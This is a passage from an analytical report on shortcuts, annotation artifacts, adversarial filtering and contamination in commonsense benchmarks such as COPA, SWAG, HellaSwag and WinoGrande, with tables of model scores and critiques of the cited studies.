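The clues explain only a small part of a model's score, even when the model used them. If accuracy on the hard items fairly estimates what a model can do without the clues, the clues added four to five points to BERT's overall score and two to three to RoBERTa's.

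The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that balanced training also improves accuracy on the hard items. When the models are trained on 500 balanced or 500 unbalanced items, accuracy on the hard items differs by 0.9 points for BERT and 0.1 for RoBERTa, well within the variation between runs. The larger gains came with 1,000 training items, so the extra training may have contributed as much as the balance.

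### A clue that balancing left in place

Balanced COPA removes clues that lie in the alternatives alone, but a model can still choose whichever alternative is closer in meaning to the premise. Han and Wang (2021) found in *Doing Good or Doing Right?* that a program measuring only similarity of meaning scored 66.8% on COPA, not far below the 69.5% they got from a trained BERT.

They then built a test in which similarity should help little. For each of the 500 test premises, they paired a plausible cause with a plausible effect and asked for each in turn. For "The accident was my fault", the alternatives are "I felt guilty", which is the effect, and "I was absent-minded", which is the cause. As with the Winograd twins, a model that ignores which one the question asks for gets exactly half of the items right.

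BERT scored 51.5%, which is barely better than that. RoBERTa fell from 86.3% on the ordinary test to 73.0%, and DeBERTa, a newer model, fell from 91.6% to 72.3%. Training on Balanced COPA lowered RoBERTa's score on this test to 69.2% and DeBERTa's to 69.8%, apparently because removing one clue left the models more dependent on another. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) call the fight against such correlations a "lost battle" in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*.

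### Four more benchmarks

COPA is small, and its problems might have been unusual. Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcutted Commonsense*, looked for shortcuts in four other benchmarks:

- ARCT, in which a model chooses the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. Other researchers had already removed word clues from it.
- ARC, a set of school science questions, usually with four options.
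- PIQA, in which a model chooses the better of two ways to reach a practical goal, such as filtering water at a campsite.
- CommonsenseQA, a set of general questions with five options (not the later yes-or-no version).

They put RoBERTa and COMET(BART), a model with additional training on a database of everyday facts, through several tests. In one they removed part of each question and retrained the model on what was left. In another, a program replaced words with close synonyms, looking for a change that would make the model give a wrong answer. Replacing "ability" with "capacity" in one option was enough in one ARC item. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent:

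| Benchmark | Chance | Full question | Part removed | After synonym changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | 50 | 83.1 | 78.5 (no reason) | 47.6 |
| ARC | 25 | 43.5 | 24.5 (no question) | 15.7 |
| PIQA | 50 | 79.5 | 73.5 (no goal) | 30.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 73.8 | 21.8 (no question) | 53.6 |

On PIQA, RoBERTa lost only six points when it was given the solutions without the goals. On ARC, the result depended on the model. With only the answer options, RoBERTa did no better than guessing, but COMET(BART) scored 34.4%, compared with 42.2% on full questions. Failing to find shortcuts with one model therefore does not prove that a dataset has none.

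Contamination does not explain these results. About 13% of the PIQA items shared word sequences with the models' training text, as did 5% of the CommonsenseQA items, 1% of the ARC items and none of the ARCT items. Leaving those items out changed RoBERTa's scores by less than one point. Single words do not explain the results either. The word with the highest coverage in PIQA was "a", with 10% coverage and 52% productivity. By the formula above, relying on it would add a fifth of a point to a model's score.

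Finally, they trained a RoBERTa model on each benchmark and tested it on the other three. The model trained on CommonsenseQA transferred best, scoring 38.4% on ARC and 68.7% on PIQA. The one trained on PIQA scored 23.0% on ARC, slightly below chance.

Branco and colleagues conclude that shortcuts probably affect ARCT, ARC and PIQA, and that CommonsenseQA is less affected. The partial-input results are good evidence for ARCT and PIQA. The synonym test is harder to interpret because the program searches for the worst case for each item, which is why scores can fall below chance. The test shows that a model is easily misled, but this could also be true of a model that had learned something real about the task.

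### Whether a model took the shortcut

As with the Winograd fragments, success without the premise shows that a shortcut is available, but it doesn't show that a model given the whole item uses that shortcut. The model that Kavumba and colleagues trained on the alternatives alone had to rely on them. A model that also sees the premise may rely more on the premise, as RoBERTa evidently did for most items.

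Showing whether a model used the shortcut or reasoning requires a further test, in which the two lead to different answers or the shortcut is missing. The easy and hard items are one such test, and Han and Wang's pairs of causes and effects are another. The conclusion applies only to the models tested and the way they were trained. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) trained RoBERTa on far fewer COPA examples and phrased the task as filling a gap in a text. With 32 examples or fewer, the model did about equally well on easy and hard items. With 100, it scored 84.6% on the easy items and 80.0% on the hard ones, so its reliance on the shortcut seems to have come with more training on COPA.

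Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, applied the same idea to 12 larger models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral. The models often beat chance on six commonsense benchmarks, including PIQA and CommonsenseQA, when shown only the answer options. The researchers then searched the benchmarks for pairs of questions in which each question's right answer was also a wrong option for the other. They reduced both questions to those two options, which produced 820 questions on which a model that sees only the options can score no more than 50%. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. This is good evidence that the better models did not rank higher because of shortcuts in the options. It is weaker evidence about the scores, since a shortcut that helped every model equally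 would leave the order unchanged.

### Later models

Models newer than BERT and RoBERTa score too high on COPA for single words to explain their results. Roemmele and Gordon report 97.6% for the largest Llama 2 model, which was given only four solved examples. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) report 99.1% for Claude 3 Opus, which was given none. A model that scores 97.6% gets 12 of the 500 test items wrong. Even if all 12 were hard items, it would still get 96% of the hard items right.

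Contamination is a more serious worry, because the test items are online. Roemmele and Gordon expect that developers kept them out of the training data but cannot be sure. Chi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate new questions about causes and effects from news articles published after the models' training data ended. Four models that had scored between 75% and 99% on COPA scored between 57% and 69% on the harder set. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the material being new, and conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge instead of reasoning. But the new questions also have deliberately misleading options, and GPT-3.5 Turbo itself got only 67% of the hard set right, so some of the drop may come from harder questions or a faulty answer key.

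Some evidence also suggests that COPA scores reflect more than skill at answering COPA. Roemmele and Gordon asked 11 models to write new items of the same kind and had people check them. Models that scored higher on COPA tended to write more valid items, with a rank correlation of 0.87, though fewer than half of the best model's items were valid.

When newer models answer correctly without seeing the question, their success is harder to interpret. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from ARC and two harder benchmarks. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 55.7% on ARC. The researchers also read 180 of the explanations that three other models wrote before answering. Some described crude tricks, such as choosing a car engine because the other options all belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers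 replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose a glass bottle. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they guessed at the question, their guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if their answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. Written explanations are not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training. But if the explanations are roughly accurate, part of this success comes from the kind of knowledge the benchmarks were meant to test.

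*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this to define shortcuts more strictly. It flags an item only if models can answer it from the options alone but cannot reconstruct the question. Its best automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 82% of items.

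## SWAG and HellaSwag: choosing the most plausible ending

COPA's creators wrote the wrong alternatives themselves, and the words they happened to favor became clues to which answers were wrong. In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this by having one program write the wrong answers and another discard those that were easy to spot.

SWAG has about 113,000 questions, drawn from captions of online videos and films. Each question gives one caption and the first words of the next, and the model chooses among four endings. In one question, a woman on a stage sits down at a piano. In the right ending, she nervously puts her fingers on the keys. In the wrong ones, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiles with someone as music plays, or watches dancers from the crowd. In the test set, the right ending is always the one from the real caption.

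### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering means building a dataset by keeping the items or wrong answers that a chosen model fails to see through. For SWAG, it had five steps:

1. A language model trained on captions writes 1,023 different endings for each context. Nine of these serve as the current wrong answers.
2. The program splits the contexts at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%).
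3. It trains a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, it looks for "easy" wrong endings, which the classifier scores below the real one. It replaces two of them per context with unused endings that get higher scores.
5. It goes back to step 2 with a new random split, and stops when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

Let *f* be the classifier's score, *x* the real ending and *y*ⱼ one of the wrong endings in use. The ending *y*ⱼ is easy if *f*(*x*) > *f*(*y*ⱼ), and the program swaps it for an unused ending *y*ₖ with *f*(*y*ₖ) > *f*(*y*ⱼ). Each round splits the data anew, so every context eventually lands in the test part, where the classifier judges endings it did not train on. For SWAG, the classifier's accuracy fell from around 60% to close to chance.

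The classifier combined four simple models based on style, such as the length of an ending and its most common words. Zellers and colleagues filtered only for style and deliberately left in endings that are unlikely whatever came before, such as riding a horse using a hose.

Workers then checked the results. For each question, a worker saw the real ending among five generated ones. The question normally went into the dataset only if the worker ranked the real ending first or second, which happened 74% of the time. The team also dropped endings that workers called gibberish.

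The method can only choose among the endings that the generator wrote, and it only hides clues that the classifier is able to find. A better classifier may find others. (The builders of WinoGrande later used a variant that removes whole questions.)

### How BERT solved SWAG

When SWAG came out in August 2018, the best model scored 59.2%, and five people voting together scored 88%. A model given only the endings scored about 43%, well above chance (25%), and Zellers and colleagues wrote that subtle artifacts probably remained in the dataset.

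Two months later, *BERT* (2018) introduced the BERT model and reported that it scored 86.3%. The human score came from 100 questions, so its standard error was about three points, and nobody could tell whether BERT had caught up with people. A newspaper nevertheless ran the headline "Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence."

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated what BERT had learned. They retrained and tested it on damaged versions of SWAG:

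| What BERT was given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words of each in random order | 60.4% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |

Scrambling the endings but keeping the context lowered BERT's accuracy by less than ten points. Trichelair and colleagues had independently tested the effect of removing the context, and BERT scored 80.9% with it and 70.0% without it. In both studies, BERT achieved about 80% of its gain over guessing from the endings alone. Trichelair and colleagues took the remaining 11 points as a sign that BERT had some understanding of the situations described.

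As with COPA, these tests show only which clues were available. BERT's learning curve suggests that it did rely on clues in the dataset. It needed only 64 training examples to beat the previous best model, but more than 16,000 to approach the human level. Zellers and colleagues concluded that during fine-tuning, BERT mostly learned to recognize the style of machine-written endings, and they called such models "rapid surface learners".

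The HellaSwag paper traced the problem to the program that wrote SWAG's wrong endings. Its researchers ran adversarial filtering again on video captions, with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy on endings from SWAG's generator never fell below roughly 75%. Nearly all of those endings evidently had some feature BERT could detect, so the filter couldn't find harder ones to replace them. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

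BERT's skill at SWAG also carried over poorly to other questions. On *CODAH* (2019), a set of commonsense questions that people wrote to fool models, BERT scored 41.3% after training on SWAG alone and 67.5% after training on CODAH's questions.

### Building HellaSwag

HellaSwag, which Zellers and colleagues released in May 2019, repeats the procedure with GPT as the generator and BERT as the classifier. It keeps the online video captions from the ActivityNet collection, drops the films, and adds passages from WikiHow, a how-to website. For each WikiHow passage, the model has to choose the text that follows.

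Filtering lowered BERT's accuracy more when the WikiHow endings were shorter. After filtering, BERT scored about 35% on one-sentence endings but stayed at about 50% on three-sentence endings, because a longer text gives the generator more chances to make a mistake that BERT can detect. The team chose two-sentence endings, on which BERT scored about 40% and people still found the task easy.

Filtering the video captions lowered BERT's accuracy to 25.5%, but people scored only 60%, which means many of the "wrong" endings were sensible. In several further rounds, workers picked out the realistic ones and the team replaced them. This raised human accuracy to 94% and also raised BERT's score. The final dataset has 70,000 questions, with 10,000 each for validation and testing.

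On HellaSwag's test set, people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%, although BERT had trained on HellaSwag's training questions. BERT scored 49.7% on activities and topics that appeared in the training set and 45.0% on new ones. A BERT model trained on SWAG rather than HellaSwag scored 34.6% on HellaSwag's validation questions, and 28% on those from WikiHow.

BERT's starting score was low partly because the team had selected wrong endings that BERT failed to detect. When they filtered the WikiHow endings with a smaller version of BERT instead, the large version scored 63%, compared with about 41% when it was the filter. The starting score of below 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how much common sense BERT had, and the later rise from that point exaggerates how much models improved.

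### From 47% to 95%

Zellers and colleagues tried to estimate how much computing it would take to reach the human level. Extending the trend of existing models gave a billion hours on a single graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, unless methods improved. Two months later RoBERTa scored 85.2%. The table shows some of the results on the leaderboard run by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in percent:

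| Date | Model | All | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT | 47.3 | 51.7 | 45.0 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2 | 74.6 | 90.9 |
| March 2020 | ALUM | 85.6 | 77.1 | 90.1 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, with ten solved examples | 95.3 | 90.1 | 98.0 |
| | People | 95.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 |

GPT-4 scored almost the same as people overall, but better on WikiHow and worse on the video captions. The human scores come from majority votes of five workers on samples of questions, and a person working alone would probably score lower.

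The HellaSwag leaderboard stopped taking submissions in November 2024. According to its notice, most people had always used the validation set, whose answers are public. Researchers still use it. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (September 2026), a paper on language model design, compares its designs on all 10,042 validation questions, zero-shot and with log-likelihood scoring. The test can still separate small experimental models, though it can hardly separate today's best ones, since GPT-4 already scored 95% in 2023.

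Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls HellaSwag "a staple probe of commonsense reasoning" on its reference page for the benchmark and says the way it was built makes it resistant to shallow heuristics. The way it was built supports only the weaker claim that HellaSwag resisted the clues BERT could find in 2019.

### Auditing the questions

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, checked the validation set and concluded that researchers should stop using it in its current state. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, annotate all 10,042 questions in two rounds. In the first, they asked it about grammar and sense. In the second, they presented each question as four complete short texts and asked whether the official answer was the best, whether others were just as good, and whether all four were nonsense. They gave Claude the official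 answer in both rounds.

The table gives the share of questions with each finding, in percent:

| Claude's judgment | All | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical prompt | 39.7 | 95.7 | 12.9 |
| At least one ungrammatical wrong answer | 39.4 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| At least one nonsensical wrong answer | 84.5 | 71.1 | 90.9 |
| Other answers as good as the official one | 21.1 | 31.3 | 16.3 |
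| All four answers nonsensical | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Official answer not the best | 3.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| High quality | 4.9 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

The figure for ungrammatical prompts is the least damaging because a reader can still understand the prompts. In one video prompt, a man "takes an knife" and explains how to sharpen it. Such errors do add noise, especially for a small model that works with word probabilities. People wrote the captions used as video prompts, and GPT wrote only the wrong endings, so Chizhov and colleagues are mistaken in blaming GPT for the errors in those prompts.

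The 21.1% of questions with several good answers would be a much more serious problem, because accuracy on them measures little more than luck. But that figure is hard to accept as it stands, given how well people scored. If 31.3% of the video questions really had two equally good answers, people would have to guess between them and could expect to score no more than about 84% on the video questions, even by majority vote. They scored 94%, and GPT-4 scored 90%.

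One possible explanation is that Claude called answers equal when most people would lean slightly toward one of them. Another is that the human score is too high, since Zellers and colleagues disqualified workers who tended to prefer generated endings when checking the data. Chizhov and colleagues did not compare Claude's labels with human judgments, so their audit can't show whether either explanation is right. Knowing the official answer may also have made Claude more likely to agree with it, in which case 3.7% understates the share of wrong answers in the key.

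A similar doubt applies to the questions for which Claude found every answer nonsensical. Qwen 2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), still chose the official answer to 83% of them when it wrote out its choice and 70% with log-likelihood scoring. The questions may be odd but answerable, or the model may have recognized the one ending that a person wrote.

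### Longer answers

The audit also found that the length of HellaSwag's answer options affects scores. In half of the questions, the longest option is at least 17% longer than the shortest. Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters, got 72% of questions right when the correct option was the longest and 59% when a wrong option was the longest.

Part of the reason may be that Chizhov and colleagues averaged the log-likelihood over tokens. This can favor long answers, because they contain more later words, which are usually easier to predict than the first few. The 13-point gap means that two models can score differently on HellaSwag because of how they respond to length. It doesn't prove that length itself changed the model's answers, since questions with long right answers may differ in other ways.

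### Removing the question

In the audit's partial-input test, Chizhov and colleagues removed the question and left only the endings. If an ending began mid-sentence, they also kept the opening words of that sentence. They tested eight models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and two with 32 billion. Unlike BERT in the SWAG experiments, these models were not specially trained on the shortened items, so they could not have learned from such training which features mark a right ending.

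On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. When the researchers replaced the question with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text, about 64% of answers across the eight smaller models stayed the same as with the real question.

An unchanged answer can be wrong both times, as the following breakdown shows, so it does not follow that the question was irrelevant in two-thirds of cases. Chizhov and colleagues come close to that conclusion when they write that the question text "does not play a decisive role" in those cases. All figures are percentages of the questions, and the two 32-billion-parameter models appear once for each way of scoring.

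| Model | Same answer, right | Same answer, wrong | Right only with the question | Right only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 32 | 39 | 14 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 43 | 26 | 19 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5, log-likelihood | 60 | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| OLMo 2, log-likelihood | 64 | 9 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5, written choice | 67 | 3 | 25 | 3 |
| OLMo 2, written choice | 45 | 5 | 41 | 5 |

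Pythia's answers hardly changed, but more than half of the unchanged ones were wrong. A weak model that prefers some endings to others and makes little use of the context would be expected to answer this way. For such a model, agreement between the two tests is evidence about the model as much as about the benchmark.

A strong model will almost inevitably have high agreement. A model that reads every question carefully and answers them all correctly will still have exactly 70% agreement if it can also pick 70% of the right endings without the question.

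Comparing accuracy with and without the question is more informative. In the written choice, the columns add up to 92% for Qwen with the question and 70% without it, and to 86% and 50% for OLMo. Both models clearly used the question. Still, Qwen's 70% is far above the 25% expected from guessing. Without the question, Qwen kept about two-thirds of its gain over guessing, and OLMo kept about two-fifths.

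The researchers also counted how many of the ten models answered each question correctly without seeing it. At least one model was right on 75% of questions, a lower share than ten independent guessers would reach. All ten were right on 18% of questions, which would almost never happen by guessing.

### Memory of the answers

Models might also succeed without the question because of contamination, meaning that they saw the test items in training. Chizhov and colleagues reject this as the main explanation because wrong answers also stayed the same when the question was removed. A memorized answer key would produce right answers, but for three of the small models, most of the unchanged answers were wrong. The researchers also shuffled the options in the written-choice format so that models could not rely on a remembered position.

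This argument works for the small models but is much weaker for the large ones, whose scores matter more to the question of human-level common sense. When Qwen wrote its choice, only 3% of its answers were wrong and unchanged, while 67% were right and unchanged, and memory could have contributed to the right ones.

HellaSwag also allows a subtler kind of contamination. The right WikiHow endings come from a public website, while GPT generated the wrong ones. The training data of a model trained on a large part of the web may well include the original article, which would make the model assign the real ending a higher probability even if the data didn't include HellaSwag itself. GPT-4's 98% on WikiHow fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with a very capable model working on the cleaner half of the dataset.

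### Common sense without a context

Chizhov and colleagues argue that a model answering without the question isn't reasoning about what happens next, and that it is unclear which abilities the test then measures. The first point is right, but success without the question doesn't have to come from a shortcut. In one of SWAG's wrong endings, a man stirs dough into a kite. Rejecting that ending takes only some idea of what dough and kites are, which is common sense by most definitions.

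In 2018, Zellers and colleagues took 100 SWAG questions that the best model of the time had answered wrongly and asked workers why the right ending was better than the one the model chose. Of the reasons given, 54% were that the right ending fitted the situation better, 14% that the wrong ending was implausible in any situation, and 18% that the wrong ending was malformed in grammar or meaning. The model had chosen these wrong endings over the right ones, so endings that are absurd in themselves are probably more common among SWAG's other wrong endings.

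Wrong endings are often both physically absurd and improbable as strings of words, as in "stirs the dough into a kite." A model may reject that ending because it has learned something about dough, or only because it has learned which words tend to go together. Even the scrambled endings do not separate these explanations, because "dough" and "kite" still appear together. Separating them would require wrong endings that describe something impossible in fluent, ordinary language, matched with right endings that are awkwardly worded.

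A high HellaSwag score is therefore good evidence that a model chooses text that people wrote over text that an older model generated. There is also reasonable evidence that the larger models use the context. A difference of a few points between two models is much harder to interpret, because it could come from better use of the context, better detection of machine-written text, or familiarity with WikiHow. The audit's percentages also don't carry over to the leading models of 2026, since it tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters.

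### GoldenSwag

Chizhov and colleagues also made a cleaner version, GoldenSwag, by removing questions in stages:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | 6 | 10,036 |
| Ungrammatical or nonsensical prompt | 4,064 | 5,972 |
| Ungrammatical or nonsensical right answer | 191 | 5,781 |
| Ungrammatical wrong answer | 1,975 | 3,806 |
| Official answer not the best | 89 | 3,717 |
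| All answers nonsensical | 23 | 3,694 |
| Several equally good answers | 583 | 3,111 |
| Large differences in length | 510 | 2,601 |
| At least seven of the ten models right without the question | 1,076 | 1,525 |

The length filter removed every question whose shortest option was more than 30% shorter than its longest. It also removed questions where the difference was 15–30% and the longest option was correct. No filter removed questions just for having a nonsensical wrong answer, so some of those questions probably remain.

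On the 1,525 questions left, the larger models scored higher than on HellaSwag and the smaller ones lower. Without the context, the smaller models fell below chance. This is weak evidence that the main problem was fixed, because the last filter made it almost certain. The filter discarded the questions that most of these same ten models had answered correctly without the context, so the rest were bound to include many that they got wrong. This is adversarial filtering again, applied to questions instead of endings. It also helps explain why the smaller models scored lower with the context, because it removed many questions that were easy for them.

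The higher scores of the two larger models are more encouraging, because the same filter put them at a disadvantage. Clearer questions and fewer disputable answers probably offset this. A fairer test of GoldenSwag would use models that had no part in selecting its questions. This report later considers whether GoldenSwag scores predict performance on other tasks better than HellaSwag scores do. The cleaning also narrowed the subject matter. All but 27 of the remaining questions come from WikiHow, so GoldenSwag covers how-to advice and almost none of the filmed everyday events that SWAG began with.

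## WinoGrande: a larger Winograd test and its paraphrased version

By mid-2019, language models were scoring around 90% on a variant of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had acquired common sense or had only found patterns in the sentences. Even expert writers tend to build their problems in the same few ways without noticing, and a model can learn patterns across many sentences that aren't visible in any single one. For WinoGrande, the team tried to avoid such patterns by using many writers and then using a program to remove the patterns that people miss.

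### Writing the twins

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote the twin sentences and earned 40 cents per pair. Each worker got a random WikiHow article, picked a word from it and wrote a pair that contained the word, which made the topics much more varied in pilot runs. Some pairs were about two people of the same gender with contrasting traits, and others were about two objects with contrasting properties. A WinoGrande sentence has a gap instead of the pronoun in a Winograd schema, and the model chooses which of two nouns fills it. In one pair, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model chooses who has less time to get ready for school in one sentence and who has more in the other.

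Three other workers checked each question. A question was kept only if most of them chose the intended answer, they found one option clearly more plausible, and the words next to the gap did not give the answer away. About 53,000 of the 77,000 questions passed.

### How AFLite removes questions

AFLite is a lighter version of the adversarial filtering behind SWAG. It deletes whole questions instead of replacing wrong answers, and it does not have to retrain a large model in every round. It works as follows:

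1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discard those. Use the resulting model to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the text.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random selection of 10,000 questions. Each classifier then predicts the answers to the questions it did not train on.
3. Give each question a score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
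4. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75. Go back to step 2, and stop after a round that deletes fewer than 500.

The classifiers are linear. Each multiplies every number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and picks the first option if the total is above zero:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b > 0

If something this simple can find the answer, the vector must already contain it in an easily readable form.

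Suppose there are only six questions, each gets 20 predictions per round, and a round can delete at most two questions. In the candle pair, a candle doesn't fit its holder because one of them is too thick (or too narrow). All the numbers are invented.

| Question | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, "weak" | 18/20 = 0.90 | | Deleted in round 1 |
| Climbing, "strong" | 17/20 = 0.85 | | Deleted in round 1 |
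| Candle, "thick" | 16/20 = 0.80 | 15/20 = 0.75 | Deleted in round 2 |
| Candle, "narrow" | 9/20 = 0.45 | 10/20 = 0.50 | Kept |
| School, "less" | 11/20 = 0.55 | 10/20 = 0.50 | Kept |
| School, "more" | 8/20 = 0.40 | 9/20 = 0.45 | Kept |

Three questions reach 0.75 in the first round, but only two can be deleted. The second round deletes one, which is below the limit, so the process stops and the "narrow" candle question remains without its twin.

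The same thing happened on a large scale in WinoGrande. AFLite left 12,282 questions, and Sakaguchi and colleagues state that about a third of them have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues' own count was 56%. Questions without a twin have no protection against rules that ignore the changed word, and researchers can't use paired scoring on them.

The climbing pair is a real example of what AFLite detected. In it, William can only climb beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak (or strong). A model can solve both sentences by matching tone, since "beginner" and "weak" are negative and "advanced" and "strong" are positive. A filter based on word counts hardly reduced such patterns. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), a follow-up paper on AFLite, says the method has an advantage over those that target known biases because it can remove biases nobody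 had identified.

But it is also common sense that a weak climber sticks to beginner walls. AFLite removes questions whose answers are easy to predict from RoBERTa's vectors, whether those vectors encode a shortcut or relevant knowledge from RoBERTa's earlier training. As with HellaSwag, this lowers the starting score of the model used for filtering.

### First scores and the effect of training data

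The human score of 94.0% on the test set is based on a majority vote of three workers per question. If the workers' errors were independent, a single worker could have been right as little as 85% of the time. The questions had also passed an earlier check in which most workers had to choose the intended answer.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% and BERT 64.9%. When the researchers trained and tested them on only the words around the gap, they scored 50.0% and 51.9%, so simple word association near the gap was of almost no use. RoBERTa's accuracy depended heavily on the amount of training:

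| Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4% |
| 640 | 58.6% |
| 2,558 | 67.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% |
| 40,938 | 79.1% |

Each fourfold increase in the number of training questions added seven to nine points at first, but the last added only 4.4. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would need more than 118,000 training questions to reach human level.

The training questions in this table include those that AFLite had discarded as biased. Both models stayed at chance when trained only on the 9,248 filtered questions, but RoBERTa reached 74.7% when trained on a random selection of about the same size. RoBERTa evidently learned something from the discarded questions that also worked on the filtered test. It may have been real knowledge, the format of the task, or a subtler pattern that AFLite missed. The filtered questions may also be too hard to learn from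 on their own.

After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa set records on five related benchmarks, including the original Winograd sentences and COPA. It scored 86.4% on COPA after training on COPA alone and 90.6% after training on WinoGrande first. The improvement surprised WinoGrande's designers because COPA involves a different task, choosing causes and effects. They took it as a sign that commonsense knowledge can carry over. But they also warned that accidental clues might have contributed to all five records, and they left open how much of the improvement such clues explain.

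### Do the items still count as Winograd schemas?

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the original challenge's designers, say that many of the filtered items break Levesque's conditions. They give three examples:

- A doctor diagnoses one man with bipolar disorder and another with anxiety, and the model has to say which had terrible nerves. "Anxiety" and "nerves" often occur together, so word association is enough.
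- A waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because one or the other "were square". The sentence has already stated which.
- A man prefers a knife to a gun for a duel because one of them "could partially injure them". It is hard to work out what this means.

The designers' paper had already described the departures from the original rules as deliberate, made to get a much larger and harder test, and noted that ordinary people still find the questions easy despite the noisier language. This fairly answers the complaint about clarity, at least for most items, but not the one about word association, since people would find the anxiety question easy too.

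Three examples also don't show how common such faults are. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) give a rough estimate in *WinoWhat*. They checked the 1,267 questions in the validation set, whose answers are public, and removed 82 (6.5%) for faults such as bad grammar or answers that can be guessed from word association. They left out another 22 because one of the researchers had doubts about them. Faults at that rate can't explain most of a model's score, but they make differences of a few points between high scores hard to interpret.

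### WinoWhat: moving the gap to the end

Gevers and colleagues rewrote the validation questions so that the gap comes last. The question about Robert and Samuel, for example, could end "so the one with less time to get ready for school was ___". They argue that a model that solves the original by reasoning about the situation should do equally well on the paraphrase, which contains the same information.

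Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, wrote candidate paraphrases. The researchers picked the best one for each question and corrected 433 by hand. Three of the researchers then reviewed a sample of 100 paraphrases. All three accepted 85, and at least two accepted 97. They checked only that each sentence was grammatical and that the gap was at the end, so the review does not show whether people find the new versions as easy as the old ones.

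They tested ten models from three families, Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT, without any training on WinoGrande:

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 69% | 58% | 11 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 72% | 62% | 10 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78% | 70% | 8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74% | 68% | 6 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 66% | 56% | 10 |
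| OPT, 1.3 billion | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 65% | 56% | 9 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 69% | 58% | 11 |

The average score fell from about 69% to 59%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the models lost about half of their advantage over chance. The largest Gemma model scored lower than the smaller Gemma model even on the original sentences. Its developers had published a score of 83.7%, so something in the setup probably didn't suit it.

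GPT-4o also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they require, and some questions fell into more than one category. Its labels agreed with a human annotator's in 83% of cases. Averaged over the ten models, the results were:

| Knowledge | Original | Paraphrased | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 71.4% | 61.9% | 9.5 |
| Social | 67.3% | 57.0% | 10.3 |
| Numerical | 67.5% | 57.6% | 9.9 |
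| Spatial | 69.9% | 63.2% | 6.7 |
| Temporal | 66.5% | 62.0% | 4.5 |

Gevers and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing lowers scores in every category. That is true of the averages, but the smallest OPT model improved by five points on both spatial and temporal questions, and the next larger model gained a point on temporal questions. These two categories contain far fewer questions than the physical and social ones, so their scores are less precise.

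### Why the scores fell

Memorization is the easiest explanation to test. If models had seen the original sentences in training, rewording them would remove the advantage of having seen them. Gevers and colleagues searched the training text of two other model families, Pythia and the first Llama, for exact copies of the validation questions. They found none in Pythia's training text, yet the largest Pythia model still fell from 63% on the original questions to 52% on the paraphrased ones. Llama's training text contained 22 of the questions, mostly quoted in academic papers, and the Llama models did not do significantly better on those. With so few copies, the comparison could have missed a real advantage, but 22 questions are only 1.7% of the set, too few to cause a drop of ten points or more.

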